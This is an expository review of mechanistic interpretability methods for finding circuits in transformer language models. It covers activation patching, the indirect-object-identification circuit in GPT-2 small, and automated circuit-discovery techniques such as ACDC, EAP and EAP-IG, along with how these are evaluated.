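# Explaining a Neural Network's Behaviour by Its Circuits: Methods and Evidence

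## What is a circuit, and what does a claim about one assert?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal computation. Training sets the network's millions or billions of numerical weights, and nobody can read them directly as one would read a program. Circuit analysis is one way to make sense of them. Researchers pick a single behaviour, meaning a pattern in the network's outputs on a stated set of inputs, and look for the small part of the network that produces it. They call that part a circuit.

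### The transformer as a graph

Most current work on circuits concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. A lookup table called the embedding gives each token a vector, or list of numbers. The model then keeps a running vector at each position in the text, and these vectors make up the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and the layers exchange information only through it. Its vectors have a few hundred dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

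Each layer adds two things to the stream, first the output of an attention layer and then the output of an MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron). If h(ℓ) is the stream after layer ℓ, then

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

and the final vector is simply the embedding plus everything that any layer has added along the way. (The equation leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, most of which analysts can fold into neighbouring weights.)

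An attention layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, each moving information between positions. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give to that position and each earlier one, takes a weighted average of what those positions hold, and adds a transformed version of that average to the stream. One set of weights determines where a head draws from and another determines what it copies, so researchers can study the two separately. An MLP layer treats each position alone. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the size of the stream. The intermediate numbers are the MLP's neurons. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the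 logits into probabilities.

Every attention head and MLP layer adds its output to the same stream, and every later component takes that stream as its input. We can therefore draw the model as a graph, with each head and each MLP layer as a node and an edge from each node to every later one. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) call this the factorized view in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, and it describes the same computation as the usual picture of stacked layers. A circuit is a subgraph, made up of some of the nodes and some of the edges between them. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that circuit researchers have studied heavily, has 144 heads (12 in each of its 12 layers) and 12 MLP layers, so it has far more subsets of these components than anyone could test one by one.

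### Features, circuits and universality

The idea of a circuit took shape in work on images. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and proposed studying its neurons and weights the way biologists study cells. They made three claims, which they labelled speculative. The first is that networks represent understandable properties of the input, called features, each as a direction in a layer's activations (the values its neurons take on a given input). A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, and the simplest case is a single neuron. The second claim, about circuits, is that the weights between features form algorithms that people can understand. The third, universality, is that similar features and circuits occur in different networks trained on different tasks.

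Olah and colleagues' main example was curve detectors, neurons that respond to a curved edge at a particular orientation. The weights into such a neuron from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer are also arranged in a curve. They are positive along the arc for detectors of similar orientation and negative for detectors of the opposite orientation. One can therefore see from the weights that the neuron responds to a row of short tangent curves. Olah and colleagues then set weights by hand based on this interpretation and obtained detectors that closely mimicked the originals. They had much less evidence for universality. They had seen curve detectors and one other low-level feature in several image networks, and they called this evidence anecdotal.

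Features do not map one-to-one onto neurons, however. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which share no subtle property that would explain the response. Such polysemantic neurons make weights hard to interpret. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the weight between them represents 25 connections. Olah and colleagues attributed the problem to what they called superposition, in which a network spreads a feature over neurons that also detect other things. They found a clean car detector in one layer, but in the next layer the network had spread the car feature over neurons that mostly detected dogs. A space of n dimensions holds only n directions at right angles to each other but exponentially many that are nearly so. This would let a network store more features than it has neurons, provided that features sharing neurons seldom occur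 together. Researchers still dispute how far superposition explains polysemantic neurons in language models, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classes superposition in those models as a hypothesis.

Researchers have also used the word "circuit" more loosely since 2020. Many papers on language models now treat whole attention heads and MLP layers as the nodes and define the behaviour with a dataset of prompts. Others trace features through the network on one prompt at a time.

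### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers test whether a component matters by changing its output while the model is running and observing the effect on the answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should continue with "Rome". A researcher might ask whether a certain MLP layer helps to produce "Rome".

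Zero ablation replaces the layer's output with zeros. This is crude because zero has no special meaning inside the network, and later layers may receive an input unlike any that occurs in normal use. Mean ablation replaces the output with the layer's average output over a dataset. If the dataset contains similar sentences about other landmarks, the average keeps what the sentences share (English, a statement about a place) and removes what is particular to the Colosseum. Resampling ablation replaces the output with the layer's output on another prompt, such as "The Louvre is in". The layer now supplies information about the wrong landmark, and if the layer matters, the answer should move from "Rome" towards "Paris".

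Resampling ablation is one use of activation patching, which means saving an internal value from a run on a source prompt and writing it into a run on a destination prompt. The choice of source determines which components the experiment picks out. Patching from "The Louvre is in" picks out components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt picks out those that represent the language.

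The direction of copying also matters. Copying a value from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run tests whether the original value was necessary for the answer "Rome". Copying the Colosseum value into the Louvre run tests whether that value is sufficient to bring "Rome" back. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two tests can give different results. If a component needs two correct inputs to give the right output, breaking either one breaks the answer, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either input is enough, restoring one brings the answer back, but breaking one has no effect. Real models contain something like this second arrangement. When researchers ablate certain heads, backup heads take over part of the work, and in one study they compensated for about 70% of the loss. An ablation with little effect is therefore weak evidence that a component is unused.

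Researchers usually measure the effect as a logit difference, here the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". The subtraction cancels whatever raises both, such as a general preference for city names. Logits also add up in a way that probabilities do not. Heimersheim and Nanda calculate that the same increase of 2 in a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting value. However, the logit difference can also increase because the logit of "Paris" falls, so a patch that damages the model indiscriminately may look like a partial recovery.

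### Scoring a circuit

Patching one component at a time suggests candidates for a circuit. To test the circuit as a whole, researchers ablate everything outside it and compare the result with the intact model. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define the faithfulness of a circuit C as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

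where m is the logit difference, "full" is the intact model and "empty" is the model with every component ablated. A circuit that does no better than the empty one scores 0. One that reaches the full model's logit difference scores 1.

The figures below are invented. In this example, the full model has a logit difference of 3.5 and the empty circuit has one of 0.5, so the denominator is 3.5 − 0.5 = 3.0.

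| Invented circuit | m(C) | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Holds most of the components that favour the right answer | 2.9 | 2.4 / 3.0 = 0.8 |
| Holds nothing relevant | 0.5 | 0 / 3.0 = 0 |
| Leaves out components that work against the right answer | 4.4 | 3.9 / 3.0 = 1.3 |
| Holds mainly components that work against the right answer | −0.1 | −0.6 / 3.0 = −0.2 |

Circuits do score above 1 in practice, because some attention heads consistently make the right answer less likely and a circuit without them outperforms the full model. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports scores for circuits that process garden-path sentences, whose opening words suggest a reading that later words show to be wrong. The circuit for one type of sentence scored 0.20 and the circuit for another scored 3.48.

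Whether a faithfulness score of 1.3 is better than 0.8 depends on the purpose of the score. Mueller and colleagues point out that some researchers look for the parts that help a model do a task, in which case higher is better, while others want a circuit that behaves as the model does, flaws included, in which case 1.3 is an error of 0.3. They therefore use two scores. If k is the share of the network's edges that a circuit keeps, and f(k) is its faithfulness at that size, one score is the area under f(k) and the other is the area between f(k) and 1. Both cover circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, so neither depends on a researcher's choice of a single size.

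### Bottom-up and top-down

Researchers build explanations either bottom-up or top-down. In bottom-up analysis, they first find the parts that matter and then work out what those parts compute. On the Colosseum prompt, they would patch every head and MLP layer in turn, keep the ones that change the logit difference, and study each of these. In top-down analysis, they start with a proposed algorithm, such as "determine the landmark's city, then output that city", and search the network for an internal value that behaves as the "city" step should. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) draws a similar contrast between finding roles for components and finding components for given roles.

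Both have known weaknesses. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, observe that the search for a circuit can be a well-defined optimisation problem, but that giving its parts a meaning still takes a great deal of manual work. Top-down tests can be statistically rigorous, yet somebody has to think of the algorithm, and for complex tasks it is often unclear what a plausible candidate would even look like. The same argument is much older in cognitive neuroscience, where bottom-up methods gained support from a fear that inaccurate theories would mislead. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) replies that bottom-up work needs assumptions too, since nobody can search every possibility. (The terms have another use that can confuse: *Representation Engineering* (2023) calls the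 study of a model's representations "top-down" and files all of mechanistic interpretability under "bottom-up".)

### Five strengths of claim

Papers use similar vocabulary for claims that differ considerably in strength. The weakest claim is that a part matters, and an ablation that shifts the output is enough to support it. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give the example of altering a layer and finding that the model refuses requests more or less often. This shows that intervening on the layer changes refusals under the tested conditions, but not that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect would hold for new kinds of prompt. Even many such results together do not reveal how the parts combine. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) analyses idealised networks with the simplest type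 of connection. In the space of all interactions that a cubic polynomial can describe, patching one site at a time cannot detect 30.0% of the dimensions when two sites are involved, and 71.4% when there are five.

A stronger claim is that a set of parts suffices for the behaviour, and the usual evidence for it is faithfulness. The entire network suffices trivially, so the claim is interesting only if the set is small. Heimersheim and Nanda are more impressed by 80% of performance from 1% of the components than by 90% from 10%. A sufficient set may still include parts that aren't needed (so it isn't minimal) or omit parts the model uses (so it isn't complete). Whether a set counts as sufficient also depends on the test. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", in which a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron combines the two words.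 Patching only the neuron's correct value into a run on random words restores "Prize", because that value already contains the head's contribution. If one instead ablates everything outside the proposed circuit, the neuron fails unless the circuit includes the head.

A claim that the parts carry out a particular algorithm goes further, since it assigns a step to each part. Outputs alone cannot show which algorithm a network uses. Sun and Toneva hand-built transformers that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, some by sorting the numbers and others by looking for duplicates, and generated 600 variants, all at least 96% accurate. Telling such networks apart requires examining their internals. One way is to intervene on the internal steps and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The theory of causal abstraction gives a precise definition of this test.

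Even if a proposed algorithm passes its tests, other algorithms may pass them too. Claiming that no other account fits is therefore a claim about all the alternatives. Joshi and colleagues argue that experiments usually leave a class of explanations that the available interventions cannot distinguish. They compare these to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) objects that papers routinely report a good faithfulness or completeness score where they should argue against the alternatives.

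The most ambitious claim is that such circuits make up the whole model. Olah and colleagues conceded that statements about circuits are "much smaller in scope than overall model behavior", but thought that with enough effort one could break statements about overall behaviour down into statements about circuits. Even a long list of successful circuits would not establish the claim unless the circuits covered what the model does on untested inputs and someone explained how they affect one another. Most existing methods explain the choice of a single token, as Barez and colleagues note, while many behaviours of interest span long stretches of text.

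### Which model, which inputs, which parts

To be complete, each of these claims must name a model, a set of inputs and a choice of parts. The model matters because two networks can do the same task differently. Earlier studies that Sun and Toneva draw on used sentences where the model must name the right one of two people. The studies found one circuit shared by GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, and another shared by the Pythia models, a separate family.

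The inputs include the prompts used for comparison. If researchers patch between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", they will find components that handle the difference between the two politicians but miss any that mark the answer as a country, because those do the same thing on both prompts. Mueller and colleagues say the comparison input largely defines the task.

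A researcher can divide the same network into layers, heads, neurons or features, and can ablate either nodes or edges. Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one of them receives. Miller and colleagues count six such choices in the design of an ablation test. They compared seven well-known studies and found that no two made all six choices the same way.

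Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much such choices can matter. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of analysis settings on GPT-2 small and the two-person task, taking every setting from a published implementation. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a standard written statement about the model. Of these runs, 7,561 produced a statement. Pairs of runs disagreed 73.2% of the time, which fell to 27.1% after Mahale held circuit size fixed and dropped it from the statement. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%.

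## How is a circuit found from the bottom up?

The two-person task that Mahale used comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which traces how GPT-2 small solves it. Wang and colleagues worked largely by hand, one group of attention heads at a time, and their study is still the standard example of bottom-up analysis. Most later automated methods are meant to speed up part of this work, and researchers often check them against the 2022 circuit.

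### The task

Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object of "gave", so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Wang and colleagues chose it partly because it can be solved by the simple procedure of listing the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left.

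They wrote 15 templates in which two people go to a shop, work together or have an argument, and one of them then gives or says something to the other. They filled these with 100 English first names and a short list of common places and objects, all one token long so that the positions in different sentences line up. Either name can come first. Over 100,000 such sentences, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong one by 3.56 on average, a difference at which the right name is about 35 times as probable. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of cases, and its average probability was 49%.

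To ablate a head, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with an average over reference sentences. These use the same templates as the IOI sentences but contain three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", so they have no repeated name and no single right answer. An average over the IOI sentences themselves would have removed too little, because every IOI sentence repeats a name. The average would still carry the information that some name occurs twice, which helps to solve the task.

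### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching measures everything that follows from changing a head's output, including effects that pass through later heads. Wang and colleagues wanted to separate direct effects from indirect ones, and for this they introduced path patching. To measure the direct effect of a head h on the answer, one proceeds as follows:

1. Run the model on an IOI sentence and on the matching three-name sentence, and save the output of every head in both runs.
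2. Run the IOI sentence again, but give h its output from the three-name sentence and hold every other head at its saved value from the IOI sentence. The MLP layers compute as usual.
3. Compare the new logit difference with the original one.

No other head's output can change in the second step, so any change in the model's output must have come from h through the residual stream and the MLP layers. The method also works when the receiver is a later head instead of the output. Researchers record the input the later head would have received, insert it in a final run on the IOI sentence, and let everything after that point compute normally.

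A head takes three inputs from the stream, and path patching can target each separately. The head compares a *query* from the current position with a *key* from each position it can attend to, and how well they match determines how much attention each position gets. The *values* supply the content that the head copies.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first looked for heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on.

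### The classes of head

Three heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) raised the logit difference strongly and directly. The first number is the layer and the second is the head within it, both counted from zero. At the last position in the sentence, these heads put 59% of their attention on "Mary" on average. Wang and colleagues suspected that they copy whatever name they attend to, and called them name mover heads. Two checks supported this. First, the more a head attended to a name, the more it wrote in the direction of that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. Second, they simulated a head that attends only to one name, by multiplying the stream at that name's position by the head's copying weights and then by the model's final matrix. The copy score, which is the percentage of the time that the name was among the top five tokens, was above 95% for all three heads and below 20% for an average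 head.

Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, had a strong effect in the opposite direction. They also attend to names but lower the logit of the name they attend to. With the sign of the copying weights reversed, their copy score was 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues speculate that these negative name movers keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

The name movers help only if they attend to "Mary" rather than "John", so Wang and colleagues next looked for what directs their attention. By path patching into the name movers' queries, they found four heads: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. These attend from the last position mainly to the second "John". When all four were patched, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Wang and colleagues called the four "S-inhibition heads" because they inhibit attention to the subject (S).

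The S-inhibition heads could be passing on the name to avoid, or the position to avoid, or both. To find out, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from altered sentences. Swapping "Mary" and the first "John", for example, leaves the information about the name correct but reverses the information about position. The results fit a simple sum:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 N

Here P is 1 if the position information is correct and −1 if it is reversed, while N is 1 for the correct name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the reversed one. Position has more than twice as much effect as the name itself. The measured logit difference was 3.55 in favour of "Mary" with both correct, and −3.16 with both reversed, which is almost as large a difference in favour of "John".

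The S-inhibition heads never attend to the first "John", so they must get its position from earlier heads. Path patching into their values led to two pairs of heads that act at the second "John". One pair, the duplicate token heads, attends to the first "John", and the other attends to the word *after* it. The second pair behaves like induction heads, which earlier work had found in other models. When a text contains A B and later A again, an induction head attends to B and makes B more likely as the next token. It depends on a previous token head, which records at B that A came before it. Wang and colleagues looked for previous token heads and found 2.2 and 4.11. They then ran the model on random tokens repeated in the same order, and each of these heads showed the attention pattern its name implies. Three more heads behaved in similar but less clear-cut ways, and they added these to the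 duplicate token and induction classes.

They also checked that these heads are the source of the position information. When they patched in the heads' outputs from sentences with altered positions, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads. When the names changed but their positions stayed the same, the effect was less than 8% as large. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the induction heads point to a position in this task, which is not their usual function.

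### Backup heads

Most of these classes contain several heads with the same function. To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated all three known ones at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over their function, and the output of the negative name movers counted less against the right answer. The output of one of them, 10.7, even began to count towards it.

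Path patching on the damaged model showed which heads now wrote the answer. Wang and colleagues kept the eight whose effect exceeded 2%, a threshold they describe as arbitrary, and called them backup name movers. In the intact model, only four of the eight behave much like name movers. Of the other four, two attend equally to both names, one mostly to the first "John", and one to the second. Wang and colleagues suggest that the backup comes from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favours tolerance to damage, but they did not test this.

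The full circuit has 26 heads:

| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Attend from the second "John" to the word after the first |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
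| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Make "Mary" less likely |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Help to copy "Mary" when the name movers fail |

Each head in the circuit works at particular positions, so the circuit includes only 1.1% of all combinations of head and position. But Wang and colleagues studied only attention heads and left every MLP layer running. The model cannot do the task without these layers, and ablating all but the first lowers the logit difference to −1.1. The circuit therefore explains how information about names moves between positions, but not what the MLP layers do to that information.

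### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit as a whole against three criteria that many later studies have adopted. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when every head outside the circuit C is ablated, and let F(M) be the same average for the full model M.

The first criterion is faithfulness, measured as the gap |F(M) − F(C)| between the model's score and the circuit's. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit retained 87% of the model's score of 3.56.

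Faithfulness can't reveal missing parts, though. Suppose a model contains two separate mechanisms for a task and either is enough. A circuit with only one of them would be perfectly faithful. Completeness is meant to catch this. It requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when the same heads are missing from both. Formally, for every subset K of the circuit,

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

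should be small. In the example with two mechanisms, one can take K to be the mechanism that the circuit contains. Without it the circuit fails completely, but the model still has the other one and carries on.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested only some of them. They tried random subsets, then whole classes such as all the name movers, and found small gaps in both cases. But when they built up subsets one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The circuit failed this test. These subsets mix heads from different classes, which makes it hard to say what the circuit is missing. One consists of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head.

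The third criterion, minimality, requires that every head in the circuit be needed. Because a similar head may make up for the loss of a single head, Wang and colleagues looked, for each head v, for a set K of other heads such that removing v still makes a difference once K is gone. For example, with the other two duplicate token heads removed, the circuit's logit difference was 1.90, and also removing duplicate token head 0.1 lowered it to 0.60. Every head passed, but some only barely. For two of the backup heads, the logit difference fell from 0.45 to 0.41, a change of about 1% of the model's logit difference.

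To see how demanding these tests are, Wang and colleagues also scored a naive circuit of 13 heads with no negative or backup name movers. Its logit difference was only 0.1 away from the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's, so it scored better on faithfulness despite being less complete. Tests on random subsets and whole classes of heads showed that the naive circuit was incomplete, but the search for the worst subset found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

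Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict the model's mistakes. If the model relies on spotting the repeated name, a prompt that repeats both names should confuse it. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names were repeated, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time instead of 0.7%. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

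### ACDC: pruning one edge at a time

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) observed that several studies of this type had followed the same steps. The researchers chose a behaviour, a set of prompts and the parts to divide the network into, then ran a long series of patching experiments to remove whatever didn't matter to the behaviour. Conmy and colleagues automated this last step with a program called Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC).

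ACDC needs a set of prompts that elicit the behaviour and a matching set of comparison prompts that don't (the literature calls these "corrupted" prompts). It measures damage with the KL divergence, a number that is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The distributions here are the full model's and the circuit's predictions for the next token. The search runs as follows:

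1. Begin with the whole graph and choose a threshold τ.
2. At the output node, take one incoming edge and replace the value it carries with the value from the comparison prompt.
3. If the KL divergence rises by less than τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise put it back.
4. Do the same for the node's other incoming edges, then for the nodes before it, until the search reaches the input.

Because removals are permanent, the order in which ACDC tests edges can change the circuit it finds. Suppose either of two edges is enough to produce the answer. ACDC removes the first one it tests, because the other still produces the answer. It then keeps the second, because the answer now depends on it. The resulting circuit shows only one of the two routes, the one tested second.

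Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on behaviours that people had already analysed. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 belonged to the circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. On the IOI task, one run on 50 sentences from a single template took eight minutes on an A100 graphics processor and returned nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified.

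That run found none of the negative name movers. ACDC recovered them at a much lower threshold, but its circuit had 443 edges and included many heads that the original study had not identified. When Conmy and colleagues replaced the KL divergence with the logit difference, the negative heads didn't appear at any threshold. Removing a head that works against the right answer improves the logit difference, so the rule always discards it.

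### EAP: estimating every edge at once

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tests, and larger models have far more edges and take longer to run. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) proposed a shortcut in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), estimates the effect of patching each edge without actually patching it:

estimated change in L = (z′ − z) · ∇L

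L is a loss, for example the logit difference with its sign reversed, so a higher L means a worse answer. The edge carries the vector z on the original prompt and z′ on the comparison prompt. The gradient ∇L is the rate at which L changes with each number in the receiving component's input, measured on the original prompt. The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding the results. In effect, EAP treats the slope at z as constant all the way to z′.

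This method is fast because it needs only two forward passes (ordinary runs of the model) and one backward pass (the procedure that computes gradients during training). The forward passes, one on each prompt, give z and z′ for every edge, and the backward pass gives every ∇L. Researchers then rank the edges by the size of their estimated effect and keep the highest-ranked ones.

The estimates are rough. When Syed and colleagues compared them with real patching in a four-layer model that completes Python documentation, the estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in the true effects and tended to be about twice as large as those effects. EAP was still often good at telling important edges from unimportant ones. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first and then using ACDC on what remains.

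An invented example shows how the estimate can fail. Suppose an edge carries a single number z, and the logit difference equals z up to a maximum of 5. On the original prompt z is 10, so the logit difference is 5. On the comparison prompt z is 0. Patching the edge therefore lowers the logit difference from 5 to 0 and raises L by 5. But at z = 10 the logit difference has already levelled off, and the slope there is zero. EAP gives

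(0 − 10) × 0 = 0

and ranks the edge as irrelevant, although the whole answer depends on it.

### EAP-IG: averaging the gradient along a path

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) addressed this problem in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. They borrowed a technique called integrated gradients, which measures the slope at several points between the two prompts and takes the average. If x and x′ are the embeddings of the original and comparison prompts, and m is the number of points, the EAP-IG score of an edge is

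(z′ − z) · (1/m) × [sum over k = 1, …, m of ∇L at x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)]

No real sentence lies halfway between two others, but one can blend their embeddings because these are just lists of numbers.

In the invented example, assume that z changes in step with the blend. With five points, z takes the values 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The slope of L is −1 at the first two and 0 at the other three, so the average is −0.4. The score is now

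(0 − 10) × (−0.4) = 4

which is close to the true effect of 5, and more points would bring it closer. Hanna and colleagues found five points sufficient in practice, so EAP-IG costs roughly five times as much as EAP, which is still very little. It can also use the KL divergence, which EAP cannot. On the original prompt, the unpatched model's divergence from itself is zero, the lowest possible value, so the gradient is zero for every edge.

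Hanna and colleagues compared EAP and EAP-IG with real activation patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six, and the gap was largest on two. In one, the model must choose a verb that agrees with its subject, and EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. Unlike EAP, the other methods gave a high score to the edge from the embedding to the first MLP layer, which turned out to be essential. In the other task, the model must name the category a word belongs to, such as "gems" for "diamonds". With 2,000 edges, the best EAP-IG circuit was fully faithful and EAP's was only half as faithful. On the IOI task, circuits from real patching soon passed a faithfulness of 0.8, but both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6.

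EAP-IG takes little compute, so researchers can apply it to larger models. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) used it on GPT-2 small and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They studied how a model predicts whether a living or a non-living thing should come next, as in "The bridge was inspected by the" and "The bridge was flooded by the". In Qwen 3 4B, a circuit with 1.74% of the edges reached 85% faithfulness. The other three models needed between 7% and 13%. Random circuits of the same size scored at least 85 percentage points lower, so the choice of edges mattered. But a circuit with a tenth of a large model's edges is far too big to interpret the way Wang and colleagues interpreted their 26 heads.

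### Learning which edges to keep

Other methods treat the search as an optimisation problem. Each part of the network gets a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of its original value to keep, and the comparison value makes up the rest. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts all the masks together, lowering as many as possible while keeping the output close to the full model's. Each mask ends up as 0 or 1, and the parts with a 1 form the circuit. Conmy and colleagues adapted an earlier method of this type, subnetwork probing, which masks whole components. Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns masks for individual edges.

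Mask methods can account for edges that matter only in combination, because the masks change together. Barez and colleagues report that these methods usually find smaller circuits than patching or gradient estimates do. They also warn that two runs may give different circuits, because the training is partly random and sensitive to settings such as the learning rate.

All of these methods start from scratch for each new behaviour. Khadka (2026) tried to avoid this in *MechRL* by using reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to teach a separate neural network how to prune. At each step, the pruning network receives a description of the remaining edges and the circuit's current faithfulness. It can remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, cut all of one component's outgoing edges, or stop. It is rewarded for making the circuit smaller and penalised heavily if faithfulness falls below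 a target.

Khadka trained one such network on 12 behaviours in GPT-2 small (four versions each of IOI, greater-than and Python documentation). The network then pruned circuits for seven new behaviours with no further training. Faithfulness, measured with the KL divergence, was 0.997 for choosing a gendered pronoun but only 0.826 for a simple syllogism. Brief extra training on the syllogism raised faithfulness to 0.92 and cut the circuit from 1,175 edges to 290. Networks trained from scratch on the new behaviours received more than twice as much training, yet their circuits were typically about 1.65 times as large. This is good evidence that Khadka's network had learned something general about pruning.

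Khadka also ran the older methods on the same behaviours. The table shows the smallest circuit that reached a faithfulness of 0.9. For ACDC and MechRL, it also shows the number of forward passes needed to find that circuit. The EAP-IG circuits come from scores based on the logit difference.

| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG | MechRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 211 edges, 11,918 passes | 1,000 edges | 1,123 edges, 2,528 passes |
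| Greater-than | 84 edges, 4,383 passes | 100 edges | 464 edges, 2,529 passes |
| Simple syllogism | 108 edges, 7,682 passes | Not reached with 3,000 edges | 290 edges, 2,446 passes |
| Capital of a country | Not reached (best 0.72) | Not reached with 3,000 edges | Not reached (0.89 with 650 edges) |

ACDC found the smallest circuit for nine of the ten behaviours in the comparison, but it was slow. EAP-IG needs almost no computation once it has its scores. It did well where a behaviour depends on a few strong edges, but its circuits became very large where the work is spread out. MechRL fell in between, though its pass counts exclude training, which takes about 600,000 passes at the start and another 40,000 for each new behaviour that gets extra training. It also relies on EAP-IG to first cut the graph from about 32,000 edges to 3,000. Khadka had to leave out induction because no faithful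 circuit was available with fewer than around 16,000 candidate edges. MechRL shows that a network can learn to search for circuits, but it is not yet a better way to find them.

### Ranking the methods

Researchers compare search methods by checking whether they recover circuits that people have already found. Conmy and colleagues scored each method by the area under a curve that plots correctly included edges against wrongly included ones. A perfect method scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. On the IOI task, ACDC scored 0.87 with the KL divergence and 0.59 with the logit difference. Syed and colleagues used the same kind of test and found that EAP beat ACDC on two of three tasks.

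The hand-made circuits may themselves be wrong. Wang and colleagues' circuit failed one of their own tests, and they described it mainly in terms of heads. To get a list of edges, Conmy and colleagues had to connect every head in one class to every head in the next, which gave 1,041 edges, some of them probably unnecessary. Hanna and colleagues add that sharing components with a circuit doesn't guarantee similar behaviour. Their circuits for naming a word's category and for naming a country's capital had a node overlap of 0.58 (shared nodes as a fraction of all nodes in either circuit). The category circuit scored 0.61 for faithfulness on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit scored only 0.2 on the category task.

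Researchers can avoid this problem by testing on networks whose mechanism is known in advance. Tracr, a tool from 2023, compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the correct circuit follows from the program. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two such networks, one that reverses a list and one that computes what proportion of the items so far are the letter x. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly with zero ablation. When the ablation used values from comparison inputs instead, it scored 0.68 on the proportion task and 0.20 on list reversal, the latter far worse than guessing. The difference came from the type of ablation, since nothing else changed. Zero ablation probably works well here because zero has a clear meaning in a compiled network, unlike in an ordinary language model. A method's success on Tracr networks may therefore be weak evidence of how it will do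 elsewhere.

InterpBench, a 2024 collection of small transformers, is meant to provide networks whose circuits are known but whose weights are more realistic than those of compiled networks. Its developers trained the networks with an added objective that makes a chosen circuit compute the output and prevents the other parts from affecting it.

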